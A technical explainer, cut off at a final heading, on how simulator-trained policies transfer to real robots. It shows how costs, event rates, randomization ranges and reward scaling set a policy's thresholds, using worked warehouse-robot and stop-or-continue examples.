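# Sim-to-real transfer of learned policies: what carries over, what stays tuned to the simulator, and how transfer is measured

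## What a policy learns in a simulator

Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in a computer model of an environment and then using it in the real environment. A policy is the learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The agent may be a walking robot, a traffic signal controller, or a language model that handles customer requests. Most of the literature is about robotics, but many learned policies for controlling particle accelerators also start out in simulation, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026).

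In a simulator, a policy learns a strategy (what to attend to, which cases are worse than others, what to do first) and numerical settings (how sure to be before acting, how hard to push, how much delay to accept to avoid a mistake). The strategy often carries over to a new environment, but the settings tend to stay at the values learned in the simulator, which may not suit the new environment.

Learning by trial and error takes many attempts, some of which can damage a robot. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, wrote that it usually requires hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours on a physical robot. Simulators run faster, can run in as many copies as the available computing power allows, and put no hardware at risk. The older way to make policies transfer was to tune the simulator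 until it behaved like the real robot. With domain randomization, engineers instead train the policy across many simulators whose parameters are drawn from a chosen range, so that the real world might resemble one more variant. Several groups had tried versions of this before 2017, including Sadeghi and Levine, who trained a quadrotor's controller only on rendered scenes. It became standard after two papers that year. Tobin and colleagues randomized what a camera sees (textures, lights, camera position), and Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomized the physics (masses, friction, the time between actions). The survey *World Models* (2026) calls randomization the most established approach to visual differences between simulation and reality. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes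 transfer without real-world fine-tuning as routine for legged robots. Robots that handle objects still typically need some real data.

### A robot that can call for help

In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot that picks and stows items in crowded fabric bins. It handles about three quarters of the item types in the company's warehouses, and when it detects that it cannot move an item, it can signal a person to take over. Simulation alone was not enough to train it, so Amazon also used physical data on touch and force. A much simpler, imaginary robot of this kind is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

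Suppose a robot has to take one item out of a bin. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the item lies, whether it is stuck behind something, and how much force its plastic bag can withstand. The robot has no direct access to most of this. It has only *observations*, here a camera image and a force sensor reading, and a stuck item can look exactly like a loose one. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Murphy (2024) therefore gives the agent an internal state, which it updates after every observation. The policy uses this internal state to pick the next *action*. Here, the robot can pull, push a neighbouring item aside, try another grip, or stop and call for help.

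The *reward* is a number that scores each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt. Suppose the designers award 1 point when the item reaches its tote, whoever gets it there, and subtract 0.01 for each second, 0.3 for each call and 4 for a damaged item. Twenty seconds of work that end with the item in the tote return 0.8. Calling at once, when the helper needs thirty seconds, returns 0.4. Twenty seconds that end in a torn bag return −4.2. Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a factor γ per step, between 0 and 1, and training then tries to maximize the expected return

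J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where π stands for the policy, r for the reward at each step, and E for the average over everything that chance can vary. The robot's returns above use γ = 1.

A *simulator* is a program that stands in for the environment. It needs rules for how each action changes the state (the dynamics), what the sensors report in each state (the observation model), and the reward. The training algorithm repeatedly runs the policy in this program and adjusts the weights of a neural network so that actions with higher returns become more likely. If all the training happens there, the simulator is the algorithm's only source of information about what a call costs or how easily a bag tears. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) describes the trained policy as an implicit function of the simulator's parameters, including those in the reward.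 Changing the assumed strength of a bag or the price of a call may therefore change the best policy.

A policy's weights normally stay fixed while the robot is at work. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey that shares its title with the Shanghai monograph, distinguish execution from training: new observations can change the robot's next action without changing the model's parameters. Direct, or zero-shot, transfer means deploying a simulator-trained policy unchanged. As the Shanghai monograph points out, "zero-shot" usually means only that nobody fine-tuned the policy on the target robot. Real data may still have been used to fit the simulator, reconstruct scenes, or choose which version of the policy to keep.

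### The reality gap and the performance gap

No simulator matches its target exactly. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that are easy to run together. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. Its main parts are a dynamics gap and a perception gap:

G_dyn = average over real (s, a) of D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) )

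G_perc = average over real s of D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) )

The first line compares the simulator's probabilities for the next state, T_sim, with the true ones, T_real, given a state s and an action a from the real system. D is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The second line makes the same comparison for O, what the sensors report in a given state. The survey also traces differences to actuators and system design, such as motors that lag behind their commands or safety stops that exist only on the real machine. The gap can also widen after deployment. A real accelerator drifts with temperature and radiation damage, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* notes, while its simulator stays the same.

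The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

A robot that averages 0.7 per item in simulation and 0.5 in the warehouse has a performance gap of 0.2.

Aljalbout and colleagues state the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimizing the performance gap, which is awkward if taken literally. A robot that calls for help on every item without trying scores 0.4 in both the simulator and the warehouse, provided helpers respond equally quickly in each. Its performance gap is zero, but it is still the worse robot. A performance gap should therefore be reported with the real score and ideally also the regret, which is the score lost relative to a reference policy optimized for the target environment.

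The formulas for the reality gap also omit how often each kind of case occurs in the simulator. A simulator could reproduce the physics and camera image of every item, making both divergences zero, and still present far fewer stuck items than the warehouse does. The Shanghai monograph lists this separately as a distribution gap, alongside an objective gap, where an episode that counts as a success in simulation would not be one in reality. The mix of cases matters because the camera images often don't show whether an item is stuck, so the policy's actions depend partly on how often items were stuck during training.

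### Why the two gaps come apart

A policy can transfer well across a large reality gap. Suppose the simulated bin has garish textures and no dust, every item in it is perfectly rigid, and the friction is off by a third. If the robot finds items by their shape, pulls gently, and eases off when the force reading climbs, most of these errors do not affect any decision that matters. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that replicating reality exactly is neither achievable in practice nor necessary, as long as the policy is robust to the differences. For controllers that plan with a model of the physics, they also question whether accurate physics is the right aim. Accuracy near high-return behaviour seems to matter more than uniform accuracy.

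The reverse case is worse. The simulator is perfect except that its bags tear at 12 newtons and real ones tear at 10. Pulling harder is quicker, so training settles on 11 newtons for stuck bags. In simulation the robot averages 0.8 per item, but in the warehouse every stuck bag tears. If one item in ten is a stuck bag, the average return drops by a tenth of the difference between 0.8 and −4.2, which is 0.5. The robot then averages 0.3 per item, less than a robot that calls every time.

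The size of the reality gap in this example depends on whose actions supply the pairs (s, a) in the formula, which the definition doesn't specify. Logs from a cautious operator who never pulls above 9 newtons would show no gap. Logs from the policy itself would show one, but only when the policy pulls on a stuck bag, and the average doesn't reflect how serious a torn bag is.

Peng and colleagues note that learned policies are prone to exploiting idiosyncrasies of the simulator, ending up with behaviour that is infeasible in the real world. If a simulator error makes an action's return higher than it would be in reality, training favours that action.

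Small errors can also accumulate. An early mistake puts the robot in a state that training hardly covered, so its next action is worse, and so on. The Shanghai monograph cites a result by Ross and Bagnell for policies that imitate an expert. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, the excess cost over T steps can be of order T²ε. With a 1 percent error rate and 100 steps, T²ε is 100, the maximum cost of the whole episode. That is a worst case, and a robot that can recover from its mistakes should stay well below it.

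### Control structure and policy calibration

The robot that tore the bags reached for the right item, detected that it was stuck, and tried a sensible remedy. Its only error was pulling too hard. Reducing the force from 11 newtons to 9 would stop the tearing but make the robot somewhat slower.

*Control structure* is the part of a policy that orders situations and actions. For example, the robot treats a stuck item as riskier than a loose one and a thin bag as riskier than a box, and it clears the neighbouring items before it pulls and pulls before it calls for help. *Policy calibration* concerns whether the policy's implicit numbers (thresholds, magnitudes, trade-off rates) suit the target environment. These numbers determine how likely a failure must look before the robot calls, and how many seconds it will work to avoid one call. If the simulated helper arrives in thirty seconds and the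 real one takes three minutes, the robot still ranks items by risk equally well, but it calls too readily because it was trained with the shorter wait.

Suppose a policy makes a single yes-or-no decision about whether the robot should call. It gives its observations z a score f(z), higher for riskier cases, and the robot calls whenever f(z) exceeds a threshold c. The structure is the order in which f ranks the cases, and the calibration is where c divides that order. The best place to divide it depends on how bad each kind of error is and on event rates. If the scores and the threshold are all positive, squaring both f and c leaves the robot's behavior unchanged, so a threshold of 0.3 means little unless we know which cases fall on either side of it.

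A neural network does not store structure and calibration separately. Training adjusts one set of weights for both, and there may be no threshold inside the network that an engineer could identify. Engineers therefore have to tell the two apart by behaviour, changing only a threshold or a scale and seeing what stays the same. If the robot still ranks the items in the same order, and does well once it calls at a different level of risk or pulls with less force, the structure was sound and the calibration was off. If no setting helps because the robot keeps mistaking stuck items for loose ones, the structure has failed.

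Some designers build part of the separation into the system. The driving policy in *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) outputs a target curvature and a desired speed, and a separate layer turns these into commands for the particular car, using a few physical parameters that engineers adjust at deployment. The network therefore doesn't encode the vehicle's own scales, though it presumably still encodes how cautiously to drive.

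The line between structure and tuning is not always sharp. If calling for help carried no penalty and help were instant, the best robot would call first and never pull, so a large enough change in one penalty also changes the order of the actions. A new setting also changes which situations the robot meets. A robot that pulls less hard will spend more time with half-freed items, which it may have seen only rarely in training. A claim that the structure carried over applies only to some range of conditions, and it helps to know that range.

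### Other things called calibration

*Confidence calibration* is agreement between stated or internal probabilities and observed frequencies. If a robot is calibrated, about 30 percent of the items to which it assigns a 30 percent chance of tearing do tear. A calibrated robot can still have the wrong threshold for calling for help, for example if it calls at 30 percent when calling is only worthwhile at 60 percent. A robot whose probabilities are all half of what they should be will still act well if its threshold is also half of what it should be.

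Engineers also use "calibration" to mean fitting a simulator to measurements. Peng and colleagues use it this way in the term "calibration error", and so does *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021). "System identification" is the clearer name for that step. In the warehouse, it would mean pulling on a few real bags until they tear and correcting the simulator's tearing force from 12 newtons to 10. The robot would keep pulling with 11 newtons until someone retrained it or changed the setting by hand.

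## How costs and event rates set a policy's thresholds

The warehouse robot's rewards determine how likely a tear must be before the robot should call for help, so nobody has to code that threshold separately. Calling at once returns 0.4. Pulling returns 0.8 if the bag holds and −4.2 if it tears, so with a tear probability of p it returns 0.8 − 5p on average. That drops below 0.4 once p exceeds 0.08, which makes the threshold 8 percent. If the real helper takes three minutes instead of thirty seconds, calling returns −1.1, and the right threshold rises to 38 percent.

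### The cost ratio

The same arithmetic covers any choice between acting and not acting against a possible event. Let c_false be the extra cost of acting when the event was not going to happen, and c_miss the extra cost of not acting when it was. If the event has probability p, acting costs (1 − p)·c_false on average and not acting costs p·c_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > p* = c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

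*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule from a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. The decision depends on a single number computed from these costs. Multiplying all four by a positive constant changes only the unit, and adding the same amount to each changes only the baseline, so neither affects the threshold. For the robot, c_false is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and c_miss is 0.4 + 4.2 = 4.6, which again gives a threshold of 8 percent. Raising the penalty for a damaged item from 4 to 8, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to 4.4 percent. Penalties for wrong answers set a language model's threshold for abstaining in the same way.

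The formula doesn't depend on how well the robot ranks bags by risk. Two robots with the same rewards should use the same probability threshold for calling, even if one has much better sensors.

### The event rate

The robot never observes p. It observes some signal x, such as a force reading, and has to infer p from it. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

p / (1 − p) = [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ] × [ b / (1 − b) ]

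Here f₁(x) is how common the signal is before the event, f₀(x) is how common it is otherwise, and b is the event rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens. The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which depends on the sensor and the physics. The second is the prior odds, which depend only on the mix of cases. Since acting pays when the odds exceed c_false / c_miss, the rule for the signal is to act when

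f₁(x) / f₀(x) > (c_false / c_miss) × (1 − b) / b

The right-hand side is the cutoff, and it depends on the costs and the event rate only through their product. Halving the odds of the event therefore moves the cutoff by the same amount as halving the cost of a miss, so an observer can't tell from a policy's decisions whether it was trained on the wrong event rate or the wrong costs.

Practitioners have long used this equivalence on purpose. Standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. Elkan showed that multiplying the number of non-events in the training data by p* / (1 − p*) has the same effect as changing that threshold to p*. Making failures common in a simulator, so that the policy gets enough practice with them, also shifts the threshold, whether or not the designers intended it.

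### A worked example: stop or continue

Suppose a machine can either stop or continue. A missed failure costs 10 and a false stop costs 1, so the machine should stop when the probability of failure exceeds 1/11, or 9.1 percent. Failures make up 20 percent of cases in the simulator and 2 percent in reality, and this is the only difference between the two. The machine reads a normally distributed signal with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 2 before a failure and 0 otherwise.

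For these two distributions the likelihood ratio is exp(2x − 2). Putting it into the rule above and solving for x gives the cutoff

x* = 1 + ½ ln[ (1/10) × (1 − b) / b ]

In the simulator (1 − b)/b is 4, so x* = 1 + ½ ln 0.4 = 0.54. In reality (1 − b)/b is 49, so x* = 1 + ½ ln 4.9 = 1.79.

A policy trained to the optimum in the simulator stops whenever the signal exceeds 0.54. In reality, it stops in 29 percent of normal cases and misses 7 percent of failures. Its average cost per case is 0.98 × 0.294 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.072 × 10 = 0.30. The table compares this policy with the alternatives over 1,000 real cases, 20 of which are failures.

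| Policy in reality | False stops | Missed failures | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop above 0.54 (transferred) | 288 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| Stop above 1.79 (optimal) | 36 | 8.4 | 0.12 |
| Never stop | 0 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Always stop | 980 | 0 | 0.98 |

The transferred policy does worse than a machine with no failure detector. Its signal is still as good as it was in simulation. In both environments, a randomly chosen failure gives a higher reading than a randomly chosen normal case 92 percent of the time. The regret is 0.18 per case, all of it due to the threshold. At a reading of 0.54, the real probability of failure is 0.8 percent. Stopping at that reading would make sense if a miss cost about 122 times as much as a false stop.

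The policy's cost per case is 0.38 in the simulator and 0.30 in reality, so comparing the scores would suggest that it improved on deployment. The score is lower because reality has fewer high-cost failures, which hides the harm from the false stops.

The effect of a wrong event rate depends on the size of the error and the quality of the signal. The simulator's cutoff is worse than never stopping only when the real failure rate is below about 3 percent. If the two means were four standard deviations apart instead of two, the transferred cutoff would cost 0.04 per case and the right one 0.02, both far below the 0.20 for never stopping. A sharp signal leaves few cases near the cutoff, so the cutoff's exact position matters less. If the error were reversed, with a policy trained at a 2 percent failure rate and deployed at 20 percent, the policy would miss 42 percent of failures and cost 0.87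 per case, slightly more than stopping every time.

### Correcting for a new event rate

An engineer who knows the real event rate can move the cutoff from 0.54 to 1.79. If the system outputs a probability, it is also possible to correct the probability and leave the threshold at 1/11. Elkan gives the conversion from an old event rate b to a new one b′:

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

With b = 0.2 and b′ = 0.02, a probability of 9.1 percent becomes 0.8 percent. The formula needs no retraining, but it assumes that only the event rate has changed, so the signals before a failure and the signals during normal operation must each look the same in both environments.

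Often nobody knows the real event rate. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from unlabelled cases. They start from the training rate, correct every predicted probability, take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new rate, and repeat until the estimate settles. In one test, they trained a neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then applied it where one class made up 10 percent of cases. The procedure estimated that share at 14.7 percent, and using this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 percent. Using the true rate gave 94.0 percent.

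Changes in event rates also make thresholds less reliable on real data. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and made some classes up to ten times as common as others in the deployment data. Cutoffs tuned on balanced development data did not transfer to the deployment data. Correcting the networks' outputs with estimated deployment frequencies cut the expected cost of decisions by an average of 25 percent. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, does not depend on event rates, so it cannot be used to detect the problem. Of 53 publications that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibrating the model.

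*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) found smaller effects after resampling five text datasets to change how common each class was. It compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over options the caller supplies, with a classifier fine-tuned on each task. Excess risk at a fixed confidence threshold grew significantly more for Jev than for the classifier on only one dataset, where the difference was 2.5 percentage points. The paper concludes that the shifts mattered less for Jev and similar models than the calibration errors they already had. This is compatible with the stopping example, which changes the odds twelvefold and counts one error as ten times as bad as the other, but it suggests that engineers should check whether a model's probabilities were right before the shift. The unlabelled correction helped on the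 two datasets where Jev's probabilities were worst, though recalibration with labelled data helped far more.

All these corrections need a probability, or at least a score with a visible cutoff, and a neural network policy may not have either. Elkan advised training a model on the data as they are and then computing decisions explicitly from its probabilities. This lets an engineer change the costs and the event rate used in those decisions.

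### Which reward changes leave the best policy alone

Designers rarely train on bare costs. They rescale rewards to make the numbers manageable, and they add small intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes are safe. A designer can replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

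R′ = k·R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where k is any positive number, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is a potential, a function that assigns a number to each state. Every optimal policy stays optimal. Any other change can make a worse action look best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

If Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the change turns it into k·Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The potential shifts every action in a state by the same amount, so the actions keep their order. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* go through the proof and describe an example of what can happen without a potential. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to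 50 metres. With a potential (and no discounting), the agent would lose exactly as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding towards it.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step is sure to preserve the optimal policy only if the policy cannot change the number of steps. The robot's penalty of 0.01 per second is such a constant, and removing it would leave the robot free to spend minutes on a single bag. Raising only the penalty for torn bags changes the threshold, because the threshold depends on the ratio of that penalty to the penalty for a call, and the change is neither a rescaling of the reward nor a potential-based term.

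These guarantees compare two reward functions in the same environment, so they do not make a policy that is optimal in the simulator optimal in reality. In the stopping example, the policy fails even though the rewards are identical in both places. The guarantees still help a designer who retrains the policy in the target environment, because the proof holds for any transition probabilities. Rescaling the reward remains safe there, and so does potential-based shaping, provided the discount factor stays the same.

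*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes another change that is safe only while the dynamics stay fixed. If every pull in the simulator tears a bag with probability 0.2, and each tear carries a penalty of 4, the designers could replace that penalty with a flat 0.8 per pull. The expected reward of each action would stay the same, and so would the best policy. But if real bags tear 2 percent of the time, the penalty for actual tears averages 0.08 per pull, while the flat penalty is still 0.8. Retraining on real data with the flat penalty would make the policy avoid tears as if they were ten times as likely as they are, because the simulator's tear rate is now part of the reward.

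Skalse and colleagues proved a much more general version. For any reward function and any two environments with different dynamics, another reward function can have the same expected rewards in the first environment but arbitrary ones in the second, wherever the transition probabilities differ. The result applies to rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, such as a penalty for a torn bag. This is a particular problem for methods that learn a reward function from behaviour in a simulator, because that behaviour may not show which of the equivalent functions is right.

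### When the overall scale of the reward matters

In the ideal case a tenfold increase in every reward changes nothing. Many training algorithms depart from this ideal by adding a bonus for randomness, which encourages the policy to explore. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced a widely used one. It maximizes

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and α, the temperature, is the weight on the bonus. In each state the best probabilities maximize the sum over actions of π(a)(Q(a) − α ln π(a)), where Q now includes future bonuses. Setting the derivative to zero, as *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) does, gives

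π(a|s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

The policy depends only on the ratio of Q to the temperature α. Haarnoja and colleagues note that dividing every reward by α absorbs the temperature into the reward, and that small rewards make the policy nearly uniform. This fits Skalse and colleagues' finding that such a policy changes when the reward is rescaled but not when potential-based shaping is added.

In the stopping example, continuing has an expected return of −10p and stopping has −(1 − p). The policy then stops with probability

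1 / (1 + exp( (1 − 11p) / α ))

The probability of stopping still crosses one half at p = 1/11, but it now rises gradually with p instead of jumping from 0 to 1. With α = 1, the policy stops 27 percent of the time even when a failure is impossible. In reality, where 98 percent of cases are normal, those stops cost at least 0.26 per case on average. The policy would do worse than never stopping even if it had trained on the correct event rate. Multiplying every reward by ten, with α still at 1, reduces the 27 percent to less than one in ten thousand. In a one-step decision like this, engineers can also restore the sharp threshold at 1/11 by deploying the most probable action instead of sampling one.

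Current algorithms usually adjust α during training to keep the policy's entropy near a preset target. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes this automatic tuning as a key advance. According to *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026), a fixed α causes trouble because the scale of Q often changes as the policy improves. If α can move freely, a tenfold increase in the rewards should produce a tenfold increase in α. The designer then chooses the target entropy instead of α. In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which covers an underwater robot that follows pipelines in simulation, α cannot fall below 0.018. Once α reaches that floor, the scale of the rewards matters again.

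Over several steps, the entropy bonus can reverse a policy's preference between states as well as blur a threshold. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example with a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a narrow tenth of the possible actions earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best policy goes to the good state and acts precisely, but an entropy bonus adds value to states where the policy can act at random. With α = 1 and actions between −1 and 1, the good state is worth about ln(0.2 × e¹) = −0.6 and the bad one about ln(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.3. Soft actor-critic learned to prefer the bad state, while PPO, a common algorithm outside this family, chose correctly. By the same formula, making every reward, positive or negative, a fifth larger would have reversed the preference.

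Zhang and colleagues saw the same failure in simulated control of a fast vehicle and a quadrotor, where only a few precise actions prevent a loss of control. On three other tasks, the bonus helped by keeping the policy from settling on a poor solution. The scale of the reward can therefore affect both the policy's strategy and its settings.

### Where the one-step analysis stops

The cutoffs of 0.54 and 1.79 are exact for a machine that makes one decision per case. Most policies make many decisions in a row, so c_false and c_miss become differences between expected future costs, which depend on the dynamics and on what the policy will do later. Suppose the machine could take a second, independent reading at no cost before any damage occurs. It would have no reason to stop on the first reading, however alarming, because it could decide better with both. With the same costs and event rate,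 the average cost in reality would fall from 0.12 to 0.06.

The discount factor also implicitly affects the threshold. The underwater robot's designers lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95 to shorten its planning horizon. If a failure carries a penalty of 10 but happens 50 steps after the decision, its discounted penalty is about 6 at γ = 0.99 and 0.8 at γ = 0.95. If a false stop carries an immediate penalty of 1, the failure probability above which the robot should stop rises from 14 percent to 57 percent.

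The threshold can change the costs and event rates used to set it. In the stopping example, the transferred policy stops 307 times per 1,000 cases, and the optimal one 47 times. If every stop calls a helper, the transferred policy produces more than six times as many calls, and each call probably takes longer to answer. A false stop then costs more than 1, which makes the low cutoff even worse. People can also change their behaviour in response to a rule. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025) shows that the most accurate rule in such a setting is either a threshold or a reversed threshold, where the reversed one gives the better outcome to the people least likely to deserve it. The reversed rule can be the more accurate one because it changes how common each kind of behaviour is.

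As with the robot that pulls less hard, moving a cutoff by hand puts the policy in situations that were rare in training. In the stopping example, about 26 percent of real cases have signals between 0.54 and 1.79, and the trained policy stopped in all of them. An entropy bonus helps a little, because a policy that sometimes continued at random during training was trained on some examples of what follows.

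## How the range of simulated conditions shapes behaviour

In the stopping example, one wrong number in the simulator, the failure rate, misplaced the policy's cutoff. A robot simulator has many uncertain numbers, such as masses, friction coefficients, motor strengths and delays. Domain randomization gives each a range, and these ranges help determine how hard the policy pushes and how much risk it accepts.

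Engineers first choose a distribution p(ξ), where ξ stands for all the randomized parameters. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws a new ξ and the policy runs in the resulting world. Training maximizes the average return over these draws:

J_DR(π) = average over ξ drawn from p(ξ) of J(π; ξ)

The engineers then deploy the policy on the real system, whose true parameters do not appear in this formula. Designers of traffic-signal controllers use the same procedure with traffic demand, and designers of language-model agents use it with software tools.

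Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* that the value estimates that guide training approximate each action's average value across the whole range of simulated conditions. An action that is excellent under the true parameters but poor under most others therefore gets a low estimate. They also state the usual expectation that a policy will be able to perform in the target environment if the range covers the target's dynamics. Such a policy may still score far below one trained for that target.

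### The range as a prior belief

Someone who believed that the real parameters were drawn at random from p(ξ) would maximize the same average that training does. The range therefore works like a prior belief. The engineers may have included extreme values only to make the policy robust, but training weights every value by how often it is sampled.

Suppose a robot lifts items with one fixed grip force and cannot sense how much force an item needs. Each unit of force below the required amount costs 9, because the item slips, and each unit above it costs 1, because the item gets squeezed. Let F(u) be the share of simulated items for which a force u is enough. A small increase in u then costs 1 per unit in a share F(u) of cases and saves 9 per unit in the rest. The best force is where the two balance:

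F(u) = 9 × (1 − F(u)), so F(u) = 0.9

The robot should use the 90th percentile of the forces in its training range. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold rule, since the robot adds force until the chance of a slip falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The table shows the result for several uniform ranges when every real item needs a force of exactly 1.0.

| Required force in training | Best fixed force | Cost in reality |
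|---|---|---|
| Always 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 to 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Widening the range from [0.5, 1.5] to [0, 2] doubles the cost, although both ranges are centred on the true value. In every row, the robot uses the same control structure of gripping and then lifting. With the range [0, 1], the robot drops the item even though the range includes the true value at its upper end.

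Training without randomization looks best here only because the guess of 1.0 is exactly right. If real items needed 1.3, the policy trained at 1.0 would have a cost of 2.7, compared with 0.1 for the one trained on [0.5, 1.5].

The width of the range matters in this example because one error is worse than the other. If slipping and squeezing were equally bad, the best force would be the median, which is 1.0 for both centred ranges. In physical tasks, the errors are more often unequal, since a fall or a crash is usually far worse than a little lost speed. This may be why wide ranges often make robots cautious.

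The shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits. If the required force in training followed a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1, the best fixed force would be 1.13, even though the distribution has no upper limit. The Shanghai monograph, *Physical AI*, warns that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value, and that overly broad ranges produce cautious policies without fixing deployment failures.

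Simulation software can change the distribution without the designer noticing. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) found an example in the simulation toolkit Isaac Lab. By default, it draws static and dynamic friction independently, in their setup both uniformly from 0.5 to 1.2. Because dynamic friction cannot physically exceed static friction, it then lowers any dynamic value that is too high to match the static one. This happens in half of the draws, so half of the simulated surfaces have equal static and dynamic friction, and the average dynamic friction is 0.73 instead of 0.85. Jenelten and colleagues restored the 0.85 average by drawing the dynamic value first and then a static value above it.

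### Policies without memory and policies that adapt

A robot has to compromise on a fixed grip force only if it cannot find out what it is holding. Many policies have to compromise in a similar way because they respond only to the current observation. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, tested such a policy on a real 1:8-scale car and a 17-metre track. During training, they multiplied the car's simulated parameters by random factors with standard deviations from 0 to 10 percent. As they varied friction more, the real laps tended to get slower and the car strayed less from the track. When they also varied mass, inertia and other parameters, the car was slower and strayed more than when they varied friction alone.

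Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute the caution to the missing memory. Without a record of past actions, the policy cannot identify which version of the car it is driving, so it must drive in a way that is feasible for all of them. With the 2 percent variation in friction they settled on, the car's fastest clean lap took 5.56 seconds, against 5.85 for an expert human driver. The simulator already fitted the real car closely, thanks to 36 minutes of recorded driving, and they concluded that randomization could not have made up for an inaccurate model.

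Other policies infer the conditions from recent history. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a 2021 method for legged robots, trains such policies in two stages. First, a policy trains in simulation with access to a compressed description of the true parameters. A second network then learns to estimate this description from recent observations and actions, which are also available on the real robot. For instance, if a leg moves less than usual for a given command, the robot may be carrying a load.

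Suppose the robot in the gripping example can test each item to measure the required force, with an error of at most 0.1 in either direction and all errors in that range equally likely. After a reading of 1.0, the true value must lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the best force is 1.08. The best force is the same whether the training range is [0.5, 1.5] or [0, 2], so the wider range no longer worsens performance.

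The adaptive robot's behaviour still depends on how it was trained. It aims for the 90th percentile of the values the reading leaves possible, because the penalty ratio is the same as before. If the reading could be off by up to 1, a reading of 1.0 would rule out nothing in either range, and the best forces would again be 1.4 and 1.8. An item that needs a force of 2.5 lies outside both ranges, so training doesn't determine what the network will do with it.

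An adaptive policy must also learn to detect changes. The Shanghai monograph recommends training data in which conditions shift mid-task, such as a payload added while the robot is moving. It also recommends redrawing each parameter as often as it varies in reality. An object's mass should stay fixed within an episode, while sensor noise should change with every reading. If the simulator redrew the mass at every step, the robot's history would contain no information about the current mass, and the policy would learn to ignore that history.

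### Ranges that widen during training

Engineers can also let an algorithm set the width of each range. Automatic domain randomization starts with narrow ranges and widens each one when the policy performs well enough within it, so conditions get harder only as the policy improves. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The Shanghai monograph reports that in ten trials the hand solved cubes that needed 15 face rotations six times, and the hardest cubes, which need 26, twice. The system also relied on a cube with built-in sensors, a conventional program that chose the rotations, and months of training.

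This rule stops widening a range when the policy begins to perform poorly in simulation. The final range therefore depends on what the policy can handle, which may have little to do with how uncertain the real parameter is. For a robot with one fixed grip force, widening the range from [0.5, 1.5] to [0, 2] would still raise the force from 1.4 to 1.8. OpenAI's policy had memory, which should have reduced this effect.

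Danesh and colleagues use recordings from the target environment to decide when to stop widening the range of simulated conditions. They train several value estimators, with an extra loss term that makes the estimators disagree on data from a slightly wider set of simulators. If the estimators' disagreement on the recordings is above a threshold, they widen the range, fine-tune the policy and measure again. The policy never has to run in the target environment during this process, so the method is safer than trial and error on hardware. However, agreement only indicates that the target data resemble the training data, and the policy could still grip at 1.8 under familiar conditions.

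### Measuring the target instead

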